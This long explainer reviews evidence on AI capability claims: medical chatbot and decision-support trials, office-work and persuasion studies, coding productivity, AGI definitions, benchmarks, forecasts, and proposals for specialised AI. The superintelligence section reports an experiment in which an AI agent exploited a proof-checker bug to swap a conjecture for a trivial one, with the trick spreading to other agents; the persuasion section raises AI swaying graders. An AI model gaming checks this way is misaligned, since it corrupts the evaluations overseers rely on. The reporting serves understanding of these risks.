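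A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or distress, but no doctor had to. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the version later published in *The Lancet*, adds that the researchers found one invented statement among 98 conversations and the doctors supplied clinical clarification in five cases.

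Eight weeks later, Brodeur and colleagues looked up each patient's final diagnosis in the clinic's records. AMIE had included it in its list of possible diagnoses in 90 percent of cases, and among its top three in 75 percent. Three evaluators also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors or nurse practitioners, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in diagnostic quality or plan safety, but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective.

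These results show that AMIE can take a useful history under supervision, but they can't show that it diagnoses as well as a doctor. The clinic sent AMIE's list of diagnoses to the clinicians before the appointments, and TechTarget reports that they could review the transcript beforehand in 44 cases. Some of the agreement between AMIE and the clinicians may therefore result from AMIE's influence, as may some of the final diagnoses in the records. However, the clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patients. With about 100 patients, the study could also have missed a modest difference in quality.

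The patients were also easier cases than average. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant women and people with mental health complaints, and all participants had a computer and spoke English as their main language.

The clinicians' advantage on cost fits other evidence. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) describes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the ones doctors chose. In Microsoft's 2025 test, o3 alone spent 2.6 times as much as the doctors. MAI-DxO's budget reduced spending to below the doctors' level, so the higher spending seems possible to correct, at least in simulated cases. Unnecessary tests are also bad for patients, because scans can involve radiation and false alarms can lead to operations.

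### A randomised trial in Kenya

The best evidence on what happens to patients comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, provide most of the care. Penda's AI Consult software reads what they type into the patient's record and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) describes a red alert that led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

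OpenAI and Penda first studied nearly 40,000 visits and reported that the software reduced diagnostic errors by 16 percent and treatment errors by 13 percent, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. But that study didn't assign clinicians at random, and reviewers identified errors from patient records, where fuller notes can make the same care look better.

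*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomised trial, run between April and July 2025. In the trial, 52 clinical officers had access to AI Consult, then running on GPT-4o, and 51 worked without it. The researchers followed up the patients for 14 days, and experts decided whether each treatment had failed.

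| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

The two groups of officers worked in different mixes of clinics, which may explain why the table shows slightly more failures with AI. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group and 9 percent of those in the other group. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. The plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the software may have made no difference.

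In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues call any such benefit modest. But only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure, so preventing five would cut failures by a quarter. The software cost four cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. Many clinics would want the software if the effect turned out to be real. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions.

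AI Consult had a clearer effect on the notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that officers with the software were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. The odds of each were about 70 percent higher.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest several reasons why better notes didn't lead to a clear improvement in health. Patients' outcomes depend on a lot that happens outside the clinic. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, which left less to improve. Officers with the software worked alongside officers without it and may have passed on what they learned from it.

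The officers often didn't follow the advice either. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. The officers followed it fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. In 716 cases, the experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

In a *JAMA* commentary, Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla predicted that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. The hospital doctor Sumant Ranji replied that the studies behind such claims mostly measure separate steps, such as choosing a test, and often use simulated patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites the Kenyan trial as a case in which the process improved without improving the outcome.

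Ranji is right that better steps in care don't guarantee better health, but he overstates the trial's result, which doesn't rule out a real benefit. The trial also can't settle the argument about AI working alone, because AI Consult depended on what the officers asked, examined and typed. The experts judged 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and without a clinician, nobody could have rejected them.

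### Testing for medical superintelligence

Researchers have started to ask what evidence a claim of medical superintelligence would need. GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) describes an article that argues current benchmarks are inadequate for judging such claims. The article calls for standardised tests, based on clinical tasks as complex as those in real practice, before hospitals use these AI systems.

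The computer scientist Deborah Raji and her colleagues had already made a similar complaint about medical exams. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they argue that exam questions can't measure clinical ability. Very few existing tests cover writing prescriptions or talking to patients, which are the jobs hospitals would give to a language model. The tests also draw on doctors' knowledge and leave out that of nurses and other staff.

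Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare AI with individual doctors or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. A claim of superintelligence requires comparison with the team, because the best available performance on a difficult case comes from specialists who can consult each other and look things up. No published study has compared MAI-DxO with such a team.

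Microsoft's next study will probably include a more typical range of patients. Inc. Russia reports that Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital behind the AMIE study, will run MAI-DxO alongside ordinary care for patients who agree, then compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. But if MAI-DxO and a doctor disagree, the comparison won't show which was right. The researchers would need to find out what happened to the patient, and even that might not show who was right, because the patient will have received only one of the two treatments.

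### Office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of jobs, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task includes files to read and requires a finished product, such as a legal brief, a slide presentation or a nursing plan.

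Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.2 reached 71 percent in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 reached 83 percent in March 2026.

Counting wins and ties together makes these scores look more impressive than they are, since two equally good workers who always tied would both score 100 percent. The scores also ignore the size of each win or loss. An accountant whose reports were slightly better than a colleague's nine times out of ten, and ruinously wrong the tenth time, would still win 90 percent of the comparisons.

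GDPval depends entirely on experts' opinions, and two graders agreed only about 71 percent of the time. Appearance also seems to have influenced them. OpenAI found that Claude did particularly well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. A client who has to rely on the numbers in a report might rank the two models differently.

The tasks are also one-off. The model receives clear instructions and all the files it needs, and delivers a single finished product. In most jobs, people have to find out what the client wants, notice when a file is missing, revise the work after a colleague objects, and remember what they agreed months earlier. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they received more context, which suggests that a model might do worse when it has to find the context itself.

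### Persuasion

Persuasion is a professional skill that researchers can measure without expert judges, by checking whether people change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed against ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters from the world championships.

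The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human experts, even though the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. In a follow-up, the experts also practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at important moments, but they still lost.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It can write a reply with a lot of relevant information in seconds, faster than any human can type. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, the coached experts were about as persuasive as the AI. The result is superhuman in a limited sense, because the AI beat some of the best persuaders available, but only in typed conversation, where speed is a large advantage. The experiments didn't test persuasion in person, where a canvasser can also use their face and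 voice.

These findings also raise a concern about tests that rely on expert opinion. If an AI system can change people's minds by supplying more information more quickly, it may also be able to persuade a grader that mediocre work is good. Blind grading doesn't prevent this, because it only hides who wrote the document.

### Research

Grading is especially difficult in research because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Peer reviewers could judge papers written by AI, but they are overworked and often disagree. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tried another method, called shadow evaluation. They took two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published, gave each paper's central question to AI agents, and asked the original authors to grade the results.

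The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, including writing the code and running the experiments. But they made no substantial progress on the questions themselves, and the original authors rejected both results.

The original authors know the question better than any reviewer could, and the agents couldn't have found the answers online because the papers were unpublished. But the authors knew they were grading an AI and had already settled on their own approach, so they might have undervalued a good answer that took a different one. Two papers are far too few to give a success rate. Still, a useful answer should have impressed at least one of the two sets of authors.

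In OpenAI's work on mathematical proofs from the same year, the agents that worked on the Navier-Stokes problem had an exact question and a program that could check their final answer. Open-ended research has neither, and much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding which experiment is worth running.

### From code to finished software

Software provides the best evidence on how much of an improvement in one task reaches the final product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They had data on when each developer used AI tools, and compared those who adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't.

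Demirer and colleagues' basic measure is the commit, a saved set of changes to a project. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits by 40 percent. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. But developers with all three kinds of tool started only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

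The number of commits is a poor measure of useful work because an agent may save its changes more often than a person would. The amount of code is an even worse measure. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) reports a 741 percent increase in code written, but this does not mean that developers produced eight times as much useful software. Some of the gap between commits and releases may therefore come from counting work that had little value.

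Programmers' own impressions aren't reliable either. According to MIT Sloan, developers report that they can now do in minutes what used to take a whole day. But *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* describes a randomised trial that the research organisation METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, and METR's later estimates are inconclusive. The programmers' error is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

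Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the gap to weak links. Before a company can release software, people have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. Faster coding does little to speed up a release if the finished code then waits for a reviewer.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is close to the shoes. In a simplified version of the standard formula, where coding (C) and all the human steps around it (H) matter equally and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

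Output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If coding rises by 180 percent, C becomes 2.8. With H still at 1, output rises by 24 percent, not far from the 30 percent the researchers observed. Even an unlimited amount of coding would raise output by only 26 percent.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four major app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in the total use of apps. The extra apps may not be very good, but people also have limited time for apps, so total use might not rise much even if apps improved a great deal.

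By the same formula, if AI tools also doubled the rate of review, testing and planning (H = 2), output would rise by about 127 percent instead of 24. The small increase in releases is therefore good evidence of what AI tools added while people still did most of the other steps, but much weaker evidence of what will happen if AI takes over those steps too.

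## Benchmark profiles, claims that AGI has arrived, and forecasts

AI became superhuman in single fields first, and it is still doing so in new ones. Whether AGI has arrived depends mostly on the definition, because people who disagree accept many of the same facts. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense hasn't arrived. Forecasts for the remaining steps differ by decades. Forecasters have often been too pessimistic about AI's progress on well-defined intellectual tasks and too optimistic about its replacing people in whole jobs.

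### A score with ten parts

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, sets out the most detailed test of whether a system is as general as a person. The paper defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a higher standard than matching a typical person. The test follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental abilities tend to go together in people. It covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

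| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | answer questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
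| Storing long-term memories | recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | list uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | mentally rotate a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | react quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Developers work around the memory problem by giving the model a long record of earlier work to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make systems look more general than they are. Using a workaround isn't cheating in itself, since people rely on notebooks too. But rereading the whole record takes a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect this approach to fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

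The total can hide a gap like this. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory would score 90, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would still be badly impaired. They recommend publishing all ten scores.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the simple average because it lets strength in one ability offset failure in another. An alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten percentages together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The paper averages the results from a range of such rules and gives GPT-5 about 24 percent. However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to small changes near zero. If a system with nine perfect scores improved from 0 to 1 percent on memory, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 63 percent. The ten separate scores are more useful than either total.

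The test also gives no credit for ability beyond that of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a later model that solved every open problem in the subject would score no higher in it. A system can therefore become far more superhuman in one field without getting closer to AGI on this measure.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and their examples are specific to English. The newest model they scored is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

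### Newer models on three tests

Results for newer models come from tests that are each much narrower. One of these, FrontierMath Tier 4, is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

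The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June, Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has seen many of the problems, though Epoch withholds some. Neither the corrections nor OpenAI's involvement could account for a rise from 5 percent to nearly 100.

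ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing learning. A system plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard set-up.

The score depends on efficiency, so it doesn't mean Astra failed 37 percent of the games. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the system needed, then squares the result. A system that finished every level but took 26 percent more actions than the human standard would score about 63 percent.

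Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different set-up, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model keeps available during a long game. Its lower score on the standard set-up therefore seems to come more from trouble keeping track of a game than from an inability to work out the rules. The standard score, which is the right one for comparing models, has also risen quickly, from 0.5 percent for the best model in March to 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 percent for Astra in September. ARC-AGI-3 may soon no longer support the claim that AI can't learn new tasks.

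METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long skilled people take to do them. The tasks are mostly in software. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In December 2025, METR estimated this horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a plausible range from under two hours to over twenty. At an 80 percent success rate, the model's horizon was only 27 minutes.

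Some gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is inevitable, because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. If Opus 4.5 had the same risk of failure in every minute of work, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, or 93 minutes. The real figure is less than a third of that. The model must have failed at many short tasks while succeeding at some very long ones, so its abilities were uneven even within software.

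Both horizons have grown since. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the 80 percent horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate, 27 minutes would become a little over three hours within a year. The 80 percent figure matters more to an employer who needs reliable work, though for some jobs even 80 percent reliability is far too low.

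### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have human-level intelligence. Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence:

1. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
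2. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and his colleagues think frontier models have reached the first two levels. They don't require the third, because very few people reach it and we still call the rest intelligent. They also don't require perfection, a body or a humanlike way of thinking. Stephen Hawking, for example, was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Chen and his colleagues also argue that language models can be intelligent even though they make things up, since people have false memories. Chen says that "the debate often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence".

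He is right that critics sometimes ask more of machines than of people, but his argument is weaker where models fail at something almost everyone can do. An ordinary person remembers last week's conversation and gets better at a job over a year. Human false memories are therefore a poor comparison for a system that stores no new long-term memories.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen's group treats people and language models as black boxes and compares their outputs. He argues that we know how language models work, and that their statistical training to predict the next token explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence.

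If neuroscientists one day fully explained how brains produce behaviour, Vannacci's rule would seem to imply that people weren't intelligent either. We can also know how developers trained a model without knowing how it solved a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, points out that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, makes a stronger objection with two colleagues in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the related point that rising scores can't show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence if the tests don't cover them all. Experiments can at least partly settle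 this disagreement. The trials in medicine, software and research support Marcus so far, since systems that did very well on tests added much less when people used them for the whole job.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that AGI is impossible. It responds in part to people who cite the universal approximation theorems, which show, roughly, that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The paper is right that this doesn't establish that AGI is possible, because the theorems show only that suitable network settings exist, not that training will find them or that intelligence is a continuous function. But refuting this argument doesn't show that AGI is impossible. The paper also cites audits that found faults in benchmarks, and FrontierMath shows that such faults are common. They matter less for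 results such as the Navier-Stokes proof, which didn't come from a benchmark.

### Jensen Huang's two declarations

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has twice announced that AGI has arrived, first in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to Mint's *Nvidia’s Huang says human-level AI has arrived. Don’t get too excited*, Fridman had suggested that an AGI could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang thought an AI agent might create an app that billions of people used for a short time. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he explained. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". In 2023 he had used a different definition, based on passing basic intelligence tests.

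Huang made his second declaration on 6 September, when he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. The Next Web (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) reports that an earlier version of the post, which he deleted, gave the figure as 300,000.

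Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say this, which he plainly did. The incentive doesn't make the claim false, but nobody can test it because Huang gave no definition this time. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticises both men. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but his argument about Astra relied on ten requirements from a bet he had made, and Forrester thinks several of them describe superintelligence.

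### How much of the dispute is about words

Several definitions are in use, and they give different answers about the same systems:

| What an AGI must do | Have current systems done it? |
|---|---|
| Do many things that nobody directly trained it to do | Yes, by 2023 |
| Show the flexible competence of an individual person | Yes, according to Chen's group |
| Create a billion-dollar company, however briefly | Huang thinks it could happen now |
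| Match the median skilled adult on most tasks | Not yet, according to DeepMind's researchers |
| Match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 |
| Learn as well as people from as little experience | No |

The first definition comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, who announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He regards the first language models as general but barely articulate, so he treats breadth and level as separate questions. The last definition is close to the view of Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet first.

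Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree about everything a language model can do and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that if human intelligence is largely a collection of narrow, brittle skills, then a system made of millions of specialised modules should count as general too. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), Rodriguez Louro and Rodger object to comparing AI with individuals at all. They argue that human intelligence is social and collective, so matching one person would mean less than it seems. DeepMind's standard for superintelligence already allows for this by requiring a system to outperform large organisations.

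The factual disagreements are narrower. They include whether models can handle unfamiliar work as well as they handle tests, and how much their poor memory will matter once developers build better workarounds. A useful experiment would be to give a model an ordinary office job for three months, with no special preparation, and compare its progress with a new employee's. Both Marcus and those who think AGI arrived in 2023 should be willing to predict the result.

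### What forecasters expect

| Forecast | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, survey of 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, April and May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 |
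| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones | Median mid-2028 |

The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave most of the 39 single tasks on its list an even chance of being possible within ten years. They rightly gave a much later date for all tasks together, since that date depends on the last task to become possible. But their dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the dates are 69 years apart. The survey randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the wording seems to have made most of the difference, and neither date deserves much confidence.

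The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gives that an 80 percent chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40 percent than to 50. The institute's definition is also demanding, since a system could outperform 95 percent of lawyers and programmers and still not count as AGI because it was only mediocre at architecture.

The AI Futures Project estimates when AI will automate programming by extrapolating trends such as METR's time horizons, then models how much that would speed up AI research. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date from late 2029 to mid-2028. He expects much more capable systems to follow soon after, so he does disagree with the panel, mainly on whether automating AI research would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else.

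Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on problems with clear answers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought an AI would need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof less than three years later. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

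Predictions about whole jobs, by contrast, have often expected AI to progress faster than it did. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI automates programming in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They later estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

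A few examples can't prove a rule, but this pattern would be expected if jobs involve many things that tests leave out. It suggests that superhuman results in well-defined fields may come sooner than experts think, while dates for AGI remain very uncertain.

### From AGI to superintelligence

The step from AGI to superintelligence could take months or decades. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways it might happen, which could all be under way at once:

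- **Scaling.** Developers keep adding computing power, data and larger models.
- **New methods.** Researchers replace today's approach with something better, which is almost impossible to predict.
- **Groups.** Many AGIs work together, as people do in a company, and achieve what none could alone.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further.

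The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short because an AGI's owner could run millions of fast copies of it, and Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this wouldn't amount to superintelligence. The first AGI would probably also start out far above human level in its strongest abilities, if developers have to wait for its weakest ones to reach that level.

Growth in computing also helps AI advance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together, these factors increase effective computing about elevenfold a year, which the researchers round down to tenfold.

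They also list seven bottlenecks that could make the step long:

| Bottleneck | Why it might slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good human-made text | Simulations, and data that AI generates by practising |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing this fast | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Methods | Neural networks of today's kind may not be enough | New research, with help from AI |
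| Harder research | The easy discoveries come first | Many more AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI may be limited to human concepts | Learning from experience, or working in groups |
| Evaluation | People can't grade superhuman work quickly enough | AI that helps to create and mark tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

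Genewein and colleagues leave open how much each bottleneck matters. They are not very worried about research getting harder. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months.

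Physical experiments are a harder limit to overcome, since faster thinking doesn't speed them up. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project finishes in just over half the time. If AI also chooses experiments well enough to need only half as many, the project still takes about a quarter of the original time. Progress could be much faster in mathematics and some kinds of programming, where little has to happen outside a computer.

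Evaluation may be the hardest bottleneck to remove, because it affects all four routes. A system that improves itself needs some way to tell whether each change made it better. If the test has a flaw, a strong enough system may learn to exploit it instead of improving. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to others. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but had no power to stop it.

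Chess programs didn't face this difficulty because the rules of chess determine the winner. Nobody has an equally reliable test for general intelligence above the human level, so developers may be able to make systems increasingly superhuman in fields with clear answers long before they can do so in other fields.

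## Proposals to build specialised systems instead of general ones

Several researchers have proposed that developers deliberately keep AI specialised, and Microsoft says it is doing something similar. The best argument for this is that people can test and limit a system more easily when they know exactly what it is for. But a system with only one job can still act on its own, and it can do great harm if the job is dangerous. Many of the best specialised products contain a general model, so a company that sells only specialised products may still need somebody to build general models.

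Some proposals would limit the breadth of a system's abilities, others would limit its autonomy, and one would prohibit only abilities far beyond human level.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could get the same abilities from a large collection of AI services as from a single agent that pursues its own goals and improves itself, which is how writers had usually pictured superintelligence. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an engine part. He called the collection "comprehensive AI services". In a talk of the same title, published by Effective Altruism (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI. The collection is general because one of its services develops new services. If a user needs something that nobody has automated, that service builds and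 tests a system for it.

Drexler wanted to separate building AI from using it. A translation program can run without the tools used to build it and doesn't rewrite itself while it works, so its developers can test it thoroughly before release. AI research could still accelerate as services automate more of it, but the improvement would happen across an industry rather than inside one program.

Drexler's translation example also shows what he meant by a bounded task. An excellent translator needs broad knowledge, including history, chemistry and psychology, but the task is narrow because it begins with one text and ends with another. AlphaFold is specialised in a stricter sense, because its knowledge is limited to proteins. Drexler's looser sense makes his proposal much easier to reconcile with today's language models.

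Drexler offered the model partly as a prediction and partly as advice. He thought self-improving agents had "no compelling value", because services could do everything useful that such agents could. The prediction has held up only in part. Companies now sell agents that work alone for hours, but they still train, release and replace these agents as products.

Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe agents, and he didn't claim that services would be safe. He expected somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevented it, because services that can develop any kind of AI would also make AGI easier to develop.

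### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre would rely more on law. He is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology. In his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human", he argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that bids in auctions has autonomy, a small language model has generality, and AlphaGo has intelligence, in the sense of high ability. Each of these systems is fairly easy to manage because it lacks the other two properties.

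Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system with all three. The chapter Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* requires it to match or beat top experts at essentially all human cognitive tasks, which is much more than matching a typical person. He proposes rules that become stricter as the properties accumulate:

| Tier | Systems covered | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | weak in all three properties | none |
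| 1 | strong in one | possibly a safety case before release, depending on the use |
| 2 | strong in two | registration before training; a safety case and independent audits before release |
| 3 | strong in all three | official approval before training; guarantees before release, including an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | above a cap on computing | prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

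A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 calculations and use at 10^20 calculations per second. He would also make developers of systems strong in all three properties liable for any harm, even without proof of negligence. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive.

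Aguirre calls the remaining systems "Tool AI". Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* includes in this category general models that answer questions without acting, as well as general systems at about human level. Engineers could also connect several components into a larger system that people can monitor. Aguirre would therefore accept very broad systems if either their autonomy or their ability stayed limited.

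### Marcus's near-term aim

Gary Marcus thinks AGI could change the world but is the wrong goal for now. His article *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* summarises an essay he wrote for the *New York Times* in October 2025. He wants companies to concentrate on "narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems" because language models invent things and make other errors. He praises examples from Google DeepMind and the self-driving car company Waymo.

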